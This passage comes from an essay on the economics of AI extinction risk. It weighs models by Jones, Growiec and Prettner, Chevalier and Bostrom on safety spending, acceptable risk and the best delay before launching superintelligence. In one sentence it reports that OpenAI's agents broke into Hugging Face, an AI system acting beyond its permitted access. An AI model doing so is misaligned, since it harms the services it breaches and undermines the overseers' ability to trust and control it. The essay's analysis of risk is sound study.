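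Ridership also doesn't show how people weigh their own lives against strangers'. According to Quartz, Waymo's cars also had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. A passenger who believes these figures might take a robotaxi because it protects her, protects pedestrians or is convenient. Her choice between two robotaxis, one safer for her and the other safer for people on the street, would show more.

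### How car risks differ from AI risks

Each robotaxi ride carries a tiny risk, and companies run millions of rides, so regulators can count crashes and withdraw a car that turns out to be dangerous. Nobody can count AI catastrophes in the same way, and if one killed everyone, no one would be left to learn from it.

The argument for allowing self-driving cars early depends on the cars being safer than the human drivers they replace. A car that is 10% safer reduces deaths from its first day, and its crashes help engineers improve it. Advanced AI would add a new danger to those people already face, in return for cures that may come later. Early use could still teach engineers how to prevent small failures, but the RAND calculation gives no reason to risk a failure that humanity could not survive.

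A nervous passenger can decline a ride in a self-driving car, but a pedestrian can't avoid the danger by refusing to use the product, and neither can someone worried about an AI catastrophe. In a 2026 poll for a group that campaigns for stricter rules, 81% of respondents were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars, including 42% who were very concerned (Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *New Polling Data Shows Overwhelming Support for Safeguards for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). In the same poll, 61% said that minimum government safety requirements for the companies would address their concerns.

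## What choices about deadly risks imply for AI safety spending

Economists have used the value of a statistical life, about $10 million, to estimate how much is worth spending to make AI safer and how much danger people should accept for faster growth. Their answers on spending range from nothing to most of what people consume. Much of the difference comes from assumptions that economists cannot test by studying wages, such as how much spending could reduce the risk.

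### From $10 million to 5% of GDP

The economist Jones starts with a multiplication. If AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone and a statistical life is worth $10 million, removing the risk is worth $100,000 to each American:

1% × $10 million = $100,000

US GDP is about $85,000 per person, so $100,000 is more than a year's output. If the danger lies within the next 20 years, people could spread the payment out at $5,000 a year, which is close to the 5% of GDP in Jones's abstract. The yearly payment doubles if the danger lies within ten years.

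The 5% is what it would be worth paying to remove the whole risk. If safety research could remove only a tenth of it, people should pay only a tenth as much. Jones made this clearer in a March 2025 draft, explaining that the figure needs adjusting for how well the spending works.

Jones also compares AI with Covid-19. During the pandemic, Americans cut back sharply on economic activity, and the country lost nearly 4% of GDP. The disease killed roughly 0.3% of the population. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large, so he suggests a similar effort could be worthwhile.

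The comparison is loose. The 0.3% is the share of people who died despite the precautions, whereas the 4% went toward saving people who would otherwise have died, whose number the comparison leaves out. People who stayed at home were also mainly protecting themselves, so they had a much stronger reason to make sacrifices than people who contribute to AI safety do.

Jones acknowledges that the analogy has many limitations and that 4% may not have been the right amount. That figure was low by the $10 million standard. In 2020, he and two other economists calculated that avoiding a pandemic with a death rate of 0.44% would have been worth 28% of GDP.

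### A model in which money buys safety

To take account of how well the spending works, Jones builds a model in which people divide their income *y* between consumption *c* and safety *x*. They choose *x* to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

Here u(c) is the satisfaction they get from consumption now, δ(x) is the chance of extinction once they have spent *x*, and V is the value of the rest of their lives. The factor β makes V count for slightly less because it lies in the future. People should keep spending until the last dollar costs them as much in lost consumption as it gains them in survival. If *s* is the share of income they spend on safety, this condition becomes

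s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests 0.01 as a cautious guess, meaning 1% more spending would lower a risk of 1% to 0.9999%. The value of life, in years of consumption, is $10 million divided by $56,000, or about 180. Multiplying 0.01, the 1% risk and 180 gives spending of 1.8% of income.

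In the baseline of his full calculation, the risk is 1%, and no amount of money can remove more than half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would achieve half of that maximum reduction, cutting the risk from 1% to 0.75%. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption.

| Assumption | Best spending, as a share of yearly GDP |
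|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| A statistical life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes in 5 years | 16.9% |
| The danger comes in 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future people count, in numbers equal to today's population | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, including risks between 0% and 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. But in 33% of them it was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

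### A problem with the baseline

The baseline numbers are inconsistent. Jones calculates that removing all of the removable risk would be worth 60% of one year's GDP, but spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 158% of one year's GDP. People would therefore pay more than twice what removing all of that risk would be worth to them, and by Jones's formula the money would remove only two-thirds of it.

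The model appears to include ten years of safety spending but only one year of the consumption that people give up to pay for it. If we count all ten years of lost consumption, optimal spending in the baseline falls to zero. A simpler check gives the same answer. Spending a year's GDP on safety would cost each American $85,000 and lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, a reduction worth $25,000 at $10 million per statistical life.

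Large spending can still be reasonable. With the correction and the same effectiveness, some spending is worthwhile if the risk is above about 2.4%. At a risk of 5%, the median answer to one version of the question in an expert survey that Jones cites, the best amount is about 8% of GDP a year. If the risk is 1% but future people count as they do in the last row of the table, the best amount is about 2.5% of GDP a year.

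Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, also questioned the effectiveness figure. His slides, *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, are dated 2023 but discuss the 2025 paper. In them, he put question marks beside the guess of 0.01, which implies spending about $1,000 per person, compared with nearly $14,000 under the baseline.

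In slides from August 2025, Jones made the more modest claim that spending $100 billion, a third of 1% of GDP or about $300 per American, is easy to justify. The spending would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by 0.003 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.997%. At the baseline effectiveness it would achieve less than half of that reduction, but the first $100 billion would probably go to the most promising research and might do much better. We can use wages to estimate the value of a given reduction, but only AI researchers can find out how much it would cost.

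### How long to run a risky AI

In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), Jones asks how long society should use an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill them. In his main example, the AI raises consumption by 10% a year, and each year of use carries a 1% chance of extinction. He says he made up the risk for illustration and chose such rapid growth to give AI the benefit of the doubt.

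After *T* years of use, consumption has grown from c₀ to c₀e<sup>gT</sup>, where *g* is the growth rate. The chance that humanity has survived is e<sup>−δT</sup>, where δ is the yearly risk. Society should choose *T* to maximise

e<sup>−δT</sup> × u(c₀e<sup>gT</sup>)

Using the AI a little longer adds g × c × u′(c) to satisfaction through growth and takes away δ × u(c) through the risk of death. Society should therefore stop when the two are equal, which happens when

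u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. If a 40-year-old's life is worth $10 million and she has 40 years left, each year is worth $250,000, about six times the $40,000 that Jones uses for average consumption. The right side is 10% divided by 1%, or 10.

In this example, AI development raises people's consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of death. At the start, a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, so the risk is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, and it makes sense to continue. As people get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable relative to what they consume. Once it is worth ten times their consumption, the loss from the risk equals the gain from growth, and they should stop. If the yearly risk were 2%, the loss would be 12% from the beginning, and they should never start.

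How long it takes to get from six to ten depends on relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When it is 1, satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption, so every doubling adds the same amount. The value of a year of life is then 6 + ln(c), where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. It reaches 10 when ln(c) is 4, so people must consume e<sup>4</sup>, or about 55, times as much as today. At 10% growth this takes 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40 years, and the chance of extinction in that time is 1 − e<sup>−0.4</sup>, or 33%.

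When relative risk aversion is 2, satisfaction is 7 − 1/c. It is 6 today and can never reach 7, and doubling today's consumption provides half of all the satisfaction that more wealth could add. The value of a year of life is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is 11/7, or about 1.57, times today's level. That takes only 4.5 years, with a 4% chance of extinction. These results match those in Jones's paper, where a relative risk aversion of 3 gives 2.4 years and 2%.

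The acceptable risk also depends on how rich people already are. With a relative risk aversion of 2, an average American would accept a yearly risk of up to 1.7% for 10% growth. Someone who consumes half as much would accept 4%, and someone who consumes twice as much would accept less than 0.8%.

Lashkari points out that wage studies also contain evidence about risk aversion. They suggest that when people's income doubles, the value they place on a statistical life rises by about 40% to 100%. In Jones's model with a relative risk aversion of 2, that value more than quadruples. Lashkari calculates that relative risk aversion would have to be between 0.3 and 0.8 to fit the studies. In Jones's example, a year of life would then never become worth ten times consumption, so society should keep using the AI until extinction was almost certain.

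Jones rejects values of relative risk aversion this low. He shows that if the value is 1 or less, people should accept any risk short of certain extinction for unlimited consumption, a conclusion he finds unappealing. He also notes that economists usually assume values above 1. His cautious results therefore combine a value of life from studies of dangerous jobs with a level of risk aversion that those studies do not support.

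### When AI also lengthens life

In Jones's second model, AI can reduce deaths from disease as well as raise consumption. Society now chooses once, between never using the AI and using it immediately with a one-time risk of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which corresponds to a life expectancy of 100 years. The table shows the highest risk worth taking if AI raises growth to 10%.

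| Relative risk aversion | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

The cautious societies in the bottom two rows become far more willing to gamble because extra years of life do not lose their value the way extra consumption does. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year, and 1% of people die each year, so a life is worth 1 ÷ (0.01 + 0.01) = 50 discounted years. If AI halved the death rate, a life would be worth 1 ÷ (0.01 + 0.005) = 67. Someone who accepted a 25% chance of immediate death to get those 67 years would have 50 on average, the same as now. The longer life alone justifies a risk of 25%, and faster growth justifies the rest of the risk these societies would accept.

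Giving the future more weight can make even larger risks acceptable. In a version of the model with unlimited consumption and a relative risk aversion of 2, Jones lowers the discount rate until the future counts almost as much as the present. If AI has no effect on disease, the acceptable risk falls from 7% to 3%, because more of the future is at stake. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because every later generation lives longer too.

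But these societies must use the AI now or never. If they could wait while engineers made it safer, they could gain most of the extra years at much lower risk. Jones mentions this possibility but leaves it out of the model, so finding the best launch date for someone who wants to stay alive requires a separate calculation.

### Giving up most of consumption

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner reach much higher figures. Their planner would give up at least 70% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. That consumption would come out of an income that AI increases by between 5% and 40% a year. With 30% growth and a discount rate of 3%, the planner would give up 87.5%.

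At 30% annual growth, consumption doubles every 2.3 years, so losing seven-eighths of it would put people only about seven years behind where they would have been. The first years would still be terrible, because people would have to live on an eighth of what they consume now.

These payments assume logarithmic utility, which implies that the planner would accept a 45% risk of immediate extinction to get the growth. Growiec and Prettner prefer a relative risk aversion of 1.5, which would lower the acceptable risk to at most 0.28%.

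Neither limit comes from choices people have made about danger. Growiec and Prettner assume that life at the minimum level of consumption is worth no more than being dead, and their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that minimum, as if someone who spends $47,000 a year could survive on $1 a year. With a relative risk aversion of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's paper.

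If we use Jones's figure of six and change nothing else, the highest acceptable risk rises from 0.28% to about 16%. Willingness to pay under logarithmic utility changes less. The smallest payment for removing a 10% risk falls from 69% of consumption to 50%, and with 30% growth and a 3% discount rate the planner would still give up 80%.

### From tiny risks to large ones

A scaffolder's extra risk of 1 in 10,000 is one hundredth of the 1% risk in Jones's calculation. Andrew Leigh, an economist and government minister, said in a speech (Australian Treasury, 2026) that standard economic tools suit small changes and risks that have a price. He thinks economists are less comfortable with unlikely events of enormous scale, especially when their probability is uncertain.

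One reason is that people cannot pay more than they have. At $10 million per statistical life, removing a 10% risk of death should be worth $1 million and removing a 50% risk should be worth $5 million, more than most people will ever earn. The table uses the satisfaction formulas from Jones's stopping problem to show how much someone would give up every year for the rest of her life to remove an immediate risk of death.

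| Risk removed | Simple multiplication | Relative risk aversion of 1 | Relative risk aversion of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% of consumption | 5.8% | 5.7% |
| 10% | 60% | 45% | 37.5% |
| 50% | 300% | 95% | 75% |

Income limits therefore make little difference at 1% if people can spread the payment over many years. At 10%, the multiplication overstates what they would pay by a third or more. Jones's spending model already allows for this, because people in it value their remaining consumption more as they give up more of it.

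The formulas can't show whether people would react to a 1% chance of death the same way as to a hundred separate chances of 1 in 10,000. Workers who take dangerous jobs may also mind danger less than other people, in which case their wages understate what most people would pay. Jones allows for such errors by trying values from $5 million to $15 million.

### Is extinction the sum of many deaths?

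Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as the same as the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person has a 10% chance of dying in both cases. At the end of *The A.I. Dilemma*, he says many people feel the two are different and that this could justify more caution about AI. Anyone who finds extinction uniquely bad, as most participants did in the utopian version of the experiment by Schubert and colleagues, would agree.

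Growiec and Prettner offer an evolutionary reason why people might put extra weight on extinction. When some people die, others can have children and the species recovers, but nobody can do so after extinction. They argue that any extra weight would act like a higher discount rate, and that they have tried several rates. This is not convincing, because people who dread extinction should accept less risk of it, while a higher discount rate can increase the risk they accept. With a relative risk aversion of 1.5 and 30% growth, raising the discount rate from 0.2% to 3% increases the acceptable risk of immediate extinction from 0.08% to 0.28%.

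The value of a statistical life also leaves out most of the people safety spending would protect. A scaffolder's wage reflects what he would pay to protect himself, but it is weak evidence of what he would pay to protect his daughter or a stranger in another country. A programme that cut the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points would save 34,000 Americans on average, worth $340 billion at $10 million each. It would also save about 766,000 people elsewhere. If Americans valued each of those lives at only $100,000, the programme would be worth another $77 billion to them.

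### What asteroid spending implies

People may care about strangers and still be unwilling to pay for their safety. In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) tests Jones's approach on asteroids, which could also cause human extinction. Governments already pay to guard against them. The United States tracks dangerous asteroids, and in 2022 a NASA spacecraft changed the path of a harmless one.

Chevalier puts the cost of this work at $3 billion, which she calls a generous estimate. She guesses that it halved the danger, lowering the chance of a collision fatal to all or much of the United States by 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years. In a population of 340 million, that saves about 4,000 lives on average:

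$3 billion ÷ 4,000 = $750,000 per life

Jones's method would put the value at $7.5 million, ten times as much. He starts from $10 million for a 40-year-old and reduces it because she will be ten years older when the danger comes.

The $750,000 figure is very uncertain. About two-fifths of the danger in Chevalier's calculation comes from smaller asteroids that could destroy a city, and she counts any such strike on the United States as if it killed every American. Excluding these asteroids raises the value to about $1.2 million. But the largest asteroids threaten everyone, and counting all eight billion people lowers the $1.2 million to about $50,000.

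A government can also pay much less for safety than the safety is worth to it. A family that buys a $20 smoke alarm does not value its lives at $20. It would reveal a low value only if it refused to buy a second alarm that was just as useful. Chevalier therefore has to assume that further spending on asteroids would have bought as much safety per dollar as the first $3 billion did. She acknowledges that if it would have bought less, the true value is higher.

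Other evidence also suggests that governments spend too little by the usual standard. RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) quotes a 2007 analysis by Jason Matheny, who concluded that ordinary values of life would justify spending $16 billion to $32 billion a year on asteroid defence, even if humanity would die out within a generation anyway. Chevalier puts US spending in 2025 at roughly $300 million.

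Low spending on asteroid defence does not prove that Americans care little about extinction. Chevalier cites a 2023 Pew survey in which 60% said asteroid defence should be a top priority for NASA and only 9% said NASA should not do it. Congress sets the budget, and few voters could judge whether $300 million is too little for a risk of a few in a million. Asteroid defence is also a public good, so each country has a reason to let others pay for it. The European Union spends about half as much per person as the United States, and most other countries spend almost nothing.

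Chevalier accepts that Jones may be right about what safety is worth, if extinction is as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. But she argues that governments have never shown they are willing to spend anything close to that much to prevent extinction. She expects it to be even harder to persuade them to act on AI, because a country that slows its own AI development gives up income that its rivals can keep earning.

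### Unknown risks and the cost of delay

*The Economics of p(doom)* lists estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe ranging from under 0.01% (LeCun) to over 95% (the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky). At $10 million per statistical life, removing the risk would be worth less than $1,000 per person on LeCun's estimate. On Yudkowsky's, simple multiplication gives over $9.5 million per person.

Lashkari notes that people who dislike unknown odds may prefer to prepare for the worst plausible estimate, which would raise spending. He also doubts that society can decide how much to spend on safety separately from how fast to develop AI, because most proposals for reducing the risk would affect development too. Jones's spending model includes only the money spent on safety, not any effect on development.

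Safety work could delay medical progress. Suppose AI would halve the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, as in Jones's second model. A one-year delay would then expose each person to an extra 0.5% chance of dying, a loss of $50,000 if a life is again valued at $10 million. The delay would be worth it only if it lowered the risk from AI by more than half a percentage point, before counting any money spent on the safety work.

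## How much delay would suit a person who wants to stay alive

Jones's imaginary societies had to choose between using AI at once and never using it. Bostrom lets people wait for a safer launch and asks which date would be best. He counts only the lives of people who already exist, and says he does not endorse that as a complete moral view. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will die of her disease if she never has it.

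### Now or never

In the simplest case, a person has L₀ years left without superintelligence and L₁ years if it goes well, and the launch has a probability *p* of killing everyone at once. Launching now gives her (1 − p) × L₁ years on average, and never launching gives her L₀. Launching therefore lengthens her expected life if

p < 1 − L₀/L₁

Bostrom sets L₀ at 40 years, roughly the gap between global life expectancy at birth and the median age of people alive today. He sets L₁ at 1,400 years, which is how long people would live on average if they always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. The limit is then 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%.

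The table applies the formula to a 25-year-old woman with 60 years left and an 80-year-old man with nine. Both life expectancies are rough assumptions.

| If the launch succeeds | Highest risk for the woman of 25 | Highest risk for the man of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| They live 1,400 years on average | 95.7% | 99.4% |
| They live 20 years longer than they otherwise would | 25% | 69% |

If success brings 1,400 years, both should accept almost any risk, and their ages hardly matter. If it brings only 20 more years, the man should accept nearly three times as much risk as the woman, because he has much less to lose.

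Few people would accept a 97% risk of death for everyone. Bostrom says in a footnote that *p* can also stand for the share of humanity that the launch kills. After he posted the paper on LessWrong, a discussion forum on reasoning and AI, one reader pointed out that, by the same arithmetic, killing almost 97% of people would be worthwhile if the survivors lived for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that the formula shows only the conditions under which average life expectancy rises, and that he does not claim such a risk is acceptable.

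### Waiting for a safer launch

Suppose a launch today has a 20% risk of failing, and each year of safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk. A one-year delay would lower the risk by two percentage points. But the average person in Bostrom's model has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year. Her death would deprive her of a long life only if an immediate launch would have succeeded, which has an 80% chance, so her risk of losing a long life by waiting is about 2.5% × 80%, or two percentage points. The gain and the loss nearly cancel out, and the best delay is only eight months.

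More generally, she should wait until the risk has fallen to

p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k)

Here m₀ is her yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ is her yearly death rate after a successful one, and *k* is the rate at which safety work lowers the risk. In this example the formula gives a risk of 18.6%. Safety work takes 9.4 years to lower the risk to that level from 50%. A starting risk of 5% is already below it, so she has no reason to wait.

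The best delay is longest when safety progress is neither very slow nor very fast. At a starting risk of 50%, the best delay is zero if safety work removes 1% of the remaining risk each year, because waiting a year would lower the risk by only half a percentage point, too little to justify the wait. It is 9.4 years if safety work removes 10% a year, and 1.7 years if it removes 90%, because most of the risk is soon gone.

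Bostrom's 2.5% annual death rate is too high, which makes waiting look worse than it is. Among eight billion people it would mean 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the actual 62 million. He gets this rate by assuming that people with an average of 40 years left face the same chance of dying every year. Most people now alive will die decades from now, so fewer would die during a short delay than he calculates. At the actual rate of about 0.78%, the best delay for a 20% risk rises from eight months to about 11 years. If the death rate of people now alive rises to 1% over the next decade as they age, the best delay is about nine years.

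The average also hides a conflict between young and old people, who would want different launch dates even if they agreed on every fact and wanted only to live as long as possible. The man of 80 has about an 11% chance of dying each year, so with the same safety progress he should want a launch as soon as the risk is below 51%. The woman of 25 has a yearly death rate of about 0.07%. If it rises to 0.3% by her mid-forties, she should wait about 21 years, until the risk is only 2%.

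### A longer, better and less certain life

Bostrom then adds other things that people care about. Each row of the table keeps the assumptions of the rows above it. In every row, safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year.

| Version of the model | Best delay if the risk is 20% | Best delay if the risk is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Future years count 3% less for each year of distance | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
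| Life after a successful launch is twice as good | None | 6.7 years |
| People dislike gambling with their lives | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting the future favours waiting because most of the benefit of a 1,400-year life is centuries away. At a 3% discount rate, those 1,400 years are worth about 33 years today, and the average person's remaining 40 years are worth 18. With discounting, success makes life less than twice as valuable, instead of 35 times. In the now-or-never case, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 44%.

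A better life after the launch is a reason to launch sooner. But even if life became infinitely better, someone facing a 50% risk should still wait 3.6 years, because the delay makes her more likely to reach that life. A large improvement also reverses the effect of discounting, since an impatient person wants the better life to start soon. If life became ten times as good, a 3% discount rate would shorten the best delay for a 50% risk from 9.1 years to 4.1.

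Risk aversion makes people prefer a later launch. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once, even though it wouldn't change their life expectancy. But risk aversion delays the launch only modestly. In the last row of the table, people would still launch when AI had an 18% to 21% chance of killing everyone.

Correcting the death rate matters less here than it did before. In the third row, using 0.78% instead of 2.5% raises the best delay for a 20% risk from zero to 2.3 years. The case for speed in that row depends more on the hope that life will become much better than on how many people would die during a delay.

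Bostrom also considers giving extra weight to people who are worse off. This favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and may not live to see a later one. Poor countries have younger populations, but he finds that people there still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

If a life were complete at about 70 and extra years added little, the best launch date would be much later, because the young would have the most to lose from a failed launch and the old would have little to gain from a successful one. Bostrom thinks this view confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often accompany it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would trade at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

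### Hurry first, pause later

A delay may be worth more once researchers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then test it directly instead of guessing what it will be like. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, safety work from that point lowers the risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year and 5% a year for the five years after that. Whether the risk starts at 20% or 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years, ending when the rate falls to 5%.

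If such a system were otherwise five years away, someone facing a 20% risk should want developers to build it at once and then pause for the same 1.3 years. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A person who followed it would have trouble answering a poll question about whether AI development should speed up or slow down, because she would want it to speed up now and slow down later.

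She should not fix the length of the pause in advance either. In one scenario, regular safety tests lengthen the average pause from 1.5 years to 3 because developers keep working on systems that fail. The average risk at launch falls from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another scenario, tests shorten the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 because developers can launch early if the results are good.

Medical progress without superintelligence would also reduce what people lose by waiting. Bostrom says that effective anti-ageing treatments, or even the expectation that they would arrive soon, could push the best launch date back considerably. But he doesn't estimate how likely such treatments are, as one LessWrong reader objected. Someone who thinks ordinary research will slow ageing within 20 years has much less reason to risk launching superintelligence now.

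### How many points is a year worth?

Matthew Barnett wants AI development to speed up, but in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026) he says that a one-year delay would clearly be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of human extinction by ten percentage points. He says a ten-year delay that lowered the risk by one point would not be worthwhile, because nearly a billion people would die of disease and ageing in the meantime.

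At 62 million deaths a year, 620 million people die in ten years. The table compares the two delays in a world of eight billion people. The last row uses Ana and Ben's assumption of 8 million deaths for each year of delay.

| | One year for ten points | Ten years for one point |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved on average by the lower risk | 800 million | 80 million |
| Lives lost if AI could prevent every death | 62 million | 620 million |
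| Lives lost if AI could prevent 8 million deaths a year | 8 million | 80 million |

The one-year delay is worthwhile whether AI could prevent every death or only 8 million a year. The ten-year delay is a very bad trade if AI could prevent every death, and breaks even if it could prevent only 8 million a year. To break even, a year of delay therefore has to lower the risk by between 0.1 and 0.78 percentage points, depending on how much medicine would improve.

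One of Barnett's readers, Charlie Guthmann, doubts that it would improve quickly. He says that a new drug takes at least seven years to win approval, and that people keep smoking and overeating although they know the dangers. Slow approval alone does not make a delay less harmful, because even if cures arrive 12 years after the AI that invents them, launching the AI a year later still postpones them by a year. But many of today's 80-year-olds would die before the cures arrived even without a delay, so a delay would mostly harm younger people.

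### Would a pause make AI safer?

Barnett expects a pause to achieve very little. He thinks AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction, and argues that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them, found faults and fixed them. He thinks AI models have also become better behaved through use, and that there is no evidence they are only pretending. He wrote this in January 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in weakens the claim that AI models' good behaviour can be relied on, though it doesn't prove that they are hiding hostile goals.

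Learning from use may also be a reason to go slowly. Another reader replied that people find it harder to adapt to a technology when it changes very fast. If engineers need a year to find and fix the faults in each generation of AI, releasing a new generation every three months leaves them less time to learn from each one.

Supporters of a pause think that a few well-timed years could cut the risk greatly, perhaps by half. If the risk were 20%, a five-year pause that halved it would lower it by two percentage points for each year of delay, more than twice the 0.78 points needed to justify the delay even if AI could prevent every death. If the risk were 5%, the same pause would lower it by half a point a year and would be worthwhile only if AI could prevent fewer than about 40 million deaths a year.

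*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) gives much larger effects. In its main scenario, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80% if developers race and 6.7% if they all keep to a 24-month pause. If AI takes twice as long to advance through its most dangerous period, the same pause lowers the chance from 87% to 26.1%. Either reduction would easily satisfy Barnett. But the model behind these figures takes the level of danger as an input, so someone who thinks the danger is small has no reason to be persuaded by them.

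The pause might also end before 24 months. In the same model, the agreement holds only until about month 19 of a planned 36-month pause, or month 25 with matched safety research. Even a delay that would suit everyone if they all kept to it won't work if one side expects the other to cheat.

Pausing AI development has its own risks, because existing AI systems can do harm during the pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares how much a month of research reduces the risk of later development with the risk of waiting for that month. If later development carries a 20% risk and a month of research removes a hundredth of it, waiting a month removes 0.2 percentage points of risk. The wait is then worthwhile if existing systems carry a 0.1% risk each month, but not if they carry a 0.3% risk.

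How long to wait also depends on the size of the risk, and even people who work on AI safety disagree about that. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, reports three estimates of the chance of human extinction:

- Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, puts it above 10% within a decade.
- Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts it at about 50%, without giving a date.
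- Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

The estimates aren't strictly comparable, since they cover different periods and conditions. But if we treat each as the risk of launching now, and assume safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk a year, the best delay in the simplest version of Bostrom's timing model is zero for a 10% risk, 9.4 years for 50% and 12.6 years for 70%. Like Ana and Ben, three people with the same values could therefore disagree about how long to wait, in this case by more than a decade.

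### Caring about more than one's own life

Even people who accepted the same facts would still disagree about the best date, because many want humanity to survive after they are dead. A little of this concern changes the best date a lot. A LessWrong reader reran Bostrom's simplest timing model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20% initial risk and 10% safety progress a year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months. Their life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to 1,008, but the risk of extinction at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%. If they were willing to give up half of their life expectancy, the best delay would be at least 28 years in every scenario the reader tested.

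It isn't clear how much people would give up. Another reader argued that people care little about the distant future, citing falling birth rates and the experiment by Schubert and colleagues, in which few people found extinction uniquely bad unless someone drew their attention to the future. Birth rates are weak evidence, though, because having a third child does almost nothing to prevent human extinction. A couple who decide against having one may still want very much to prevent it.

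Barnett gives extinction less weight for a different reason. He says that if AI killed everyone, it would probably build a civilisation of its own, so intelligent life would continue. He would still regard the deaths of eight billion people as an absolute disaster, but not as the loss of everything the future might contain. This may persuade someone who values intelligent life of any kind, but a civilisation of machines would do nothing for someone who wants her grandchildren to grow up.

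Concern for relatives can favour either a later or an earlier launch. Bostrom points out that a grandfather might accept a later launch for his grandchildren's sake, while they might want an earlier one for his. He thinks the two effects may roughly cancel out.

### Who may take the gamble?

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to surgery, but a surgeon needs the patient's consent, and nobody can ask eight billion people for theirs. Jan Kulveit objects that the comparison leaves out the patient's own preferences and lets a planner decide when to operate. Another reader adds that failed surgery kills only the patient, while a failed launch would kill the people who accepted the risk, their children and everyone who refused it.

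People who hold this view would still object if the risk fell from 20% to 5%, because a company or government would still be putting others in mortal danger without permission, just as Clara objected to deaths that somebody imposed. Better safety research might make them less worried, but they would still think nobody had the right to decide for them.

Bostrom replies that his analysis can help people judge their own interests, no matter who makes the decision. He also expects the real decision will not come from an ideal or fully legitimate process, so he thinks it is useful to know which way to nudge it.

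Supporters of speed can make a similar complaint about delay. In the discussion of Bostrom's paper, one reader compared a government that blocks AI research to a gunman who stops a surgeon from saving a patient. Another replied that the disease kills the patient, and that withholding a cure nobody has invented yet is different from causing a death. Someone who accepts this distinction could support a delay that leads to more deaths on average than it prevents, but someone who counts all deaths equally could not.

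A rule requiring everyone's consent would not settle the matter either, because some people would refuse any risk from AI and some dying patients would refuse any delay. The rule would therefore block both launching AI and delaying it. People would have to agree on a fair way to decide, such as a vote, and accept that it would leave some of them facing a danger they had rejected.

### Do older and sicker people want speed?

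If people cared only about their own survival and shared the same beliefs about AI, the old and the sick should be the most eager for fast AI development. AP-NORC's results by age fit this prediction, but the Axios Harris poll's results contradict it. Neither poll compared sick people with healthy ones, so the prediction about illness remains untested.

People's beliefs about AI could easily hide the effect of age on how much delay they want. The mathematician Olle Häggström is 58 and worries that AI could kill him before he is 65. In *full speed ahead*, he calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. If he is right about the danger, a slower pace is better for his own survival as well as everyone else's. A man of his age who expected AI to cure cancer safely might want faster development to improve his own chances of survival.

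Older people may also doubt that AI will help them live longer, or that it will do so in time. Suppose again that a successful launch leads to a treatment that adds 20 years of life, but doctors can offer it only 20 years after the launch. If the man of 80 has a one-in-ten chance of living that long, AI adds two years to his remaining life expectancy, raising it from nine years to 11. The highest risk he should accept falls from 69% to 18%. The woman of 25 will almost certainly live to receive the treatment, so her limit stays close to 25%. If the wait is long enough, the prediction reverses, and the young should be keener on speed than the old.

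Some older people may also never have connected superintelligence with a longer life, which could explain some of the answers in the survey about living for ever. An 80-year-old woman who hasn't made the connection may want to live to 150 and still see faster AI only as a danger. Her answer would not match Bostrom's prediction even if staying alive were all she cared about.

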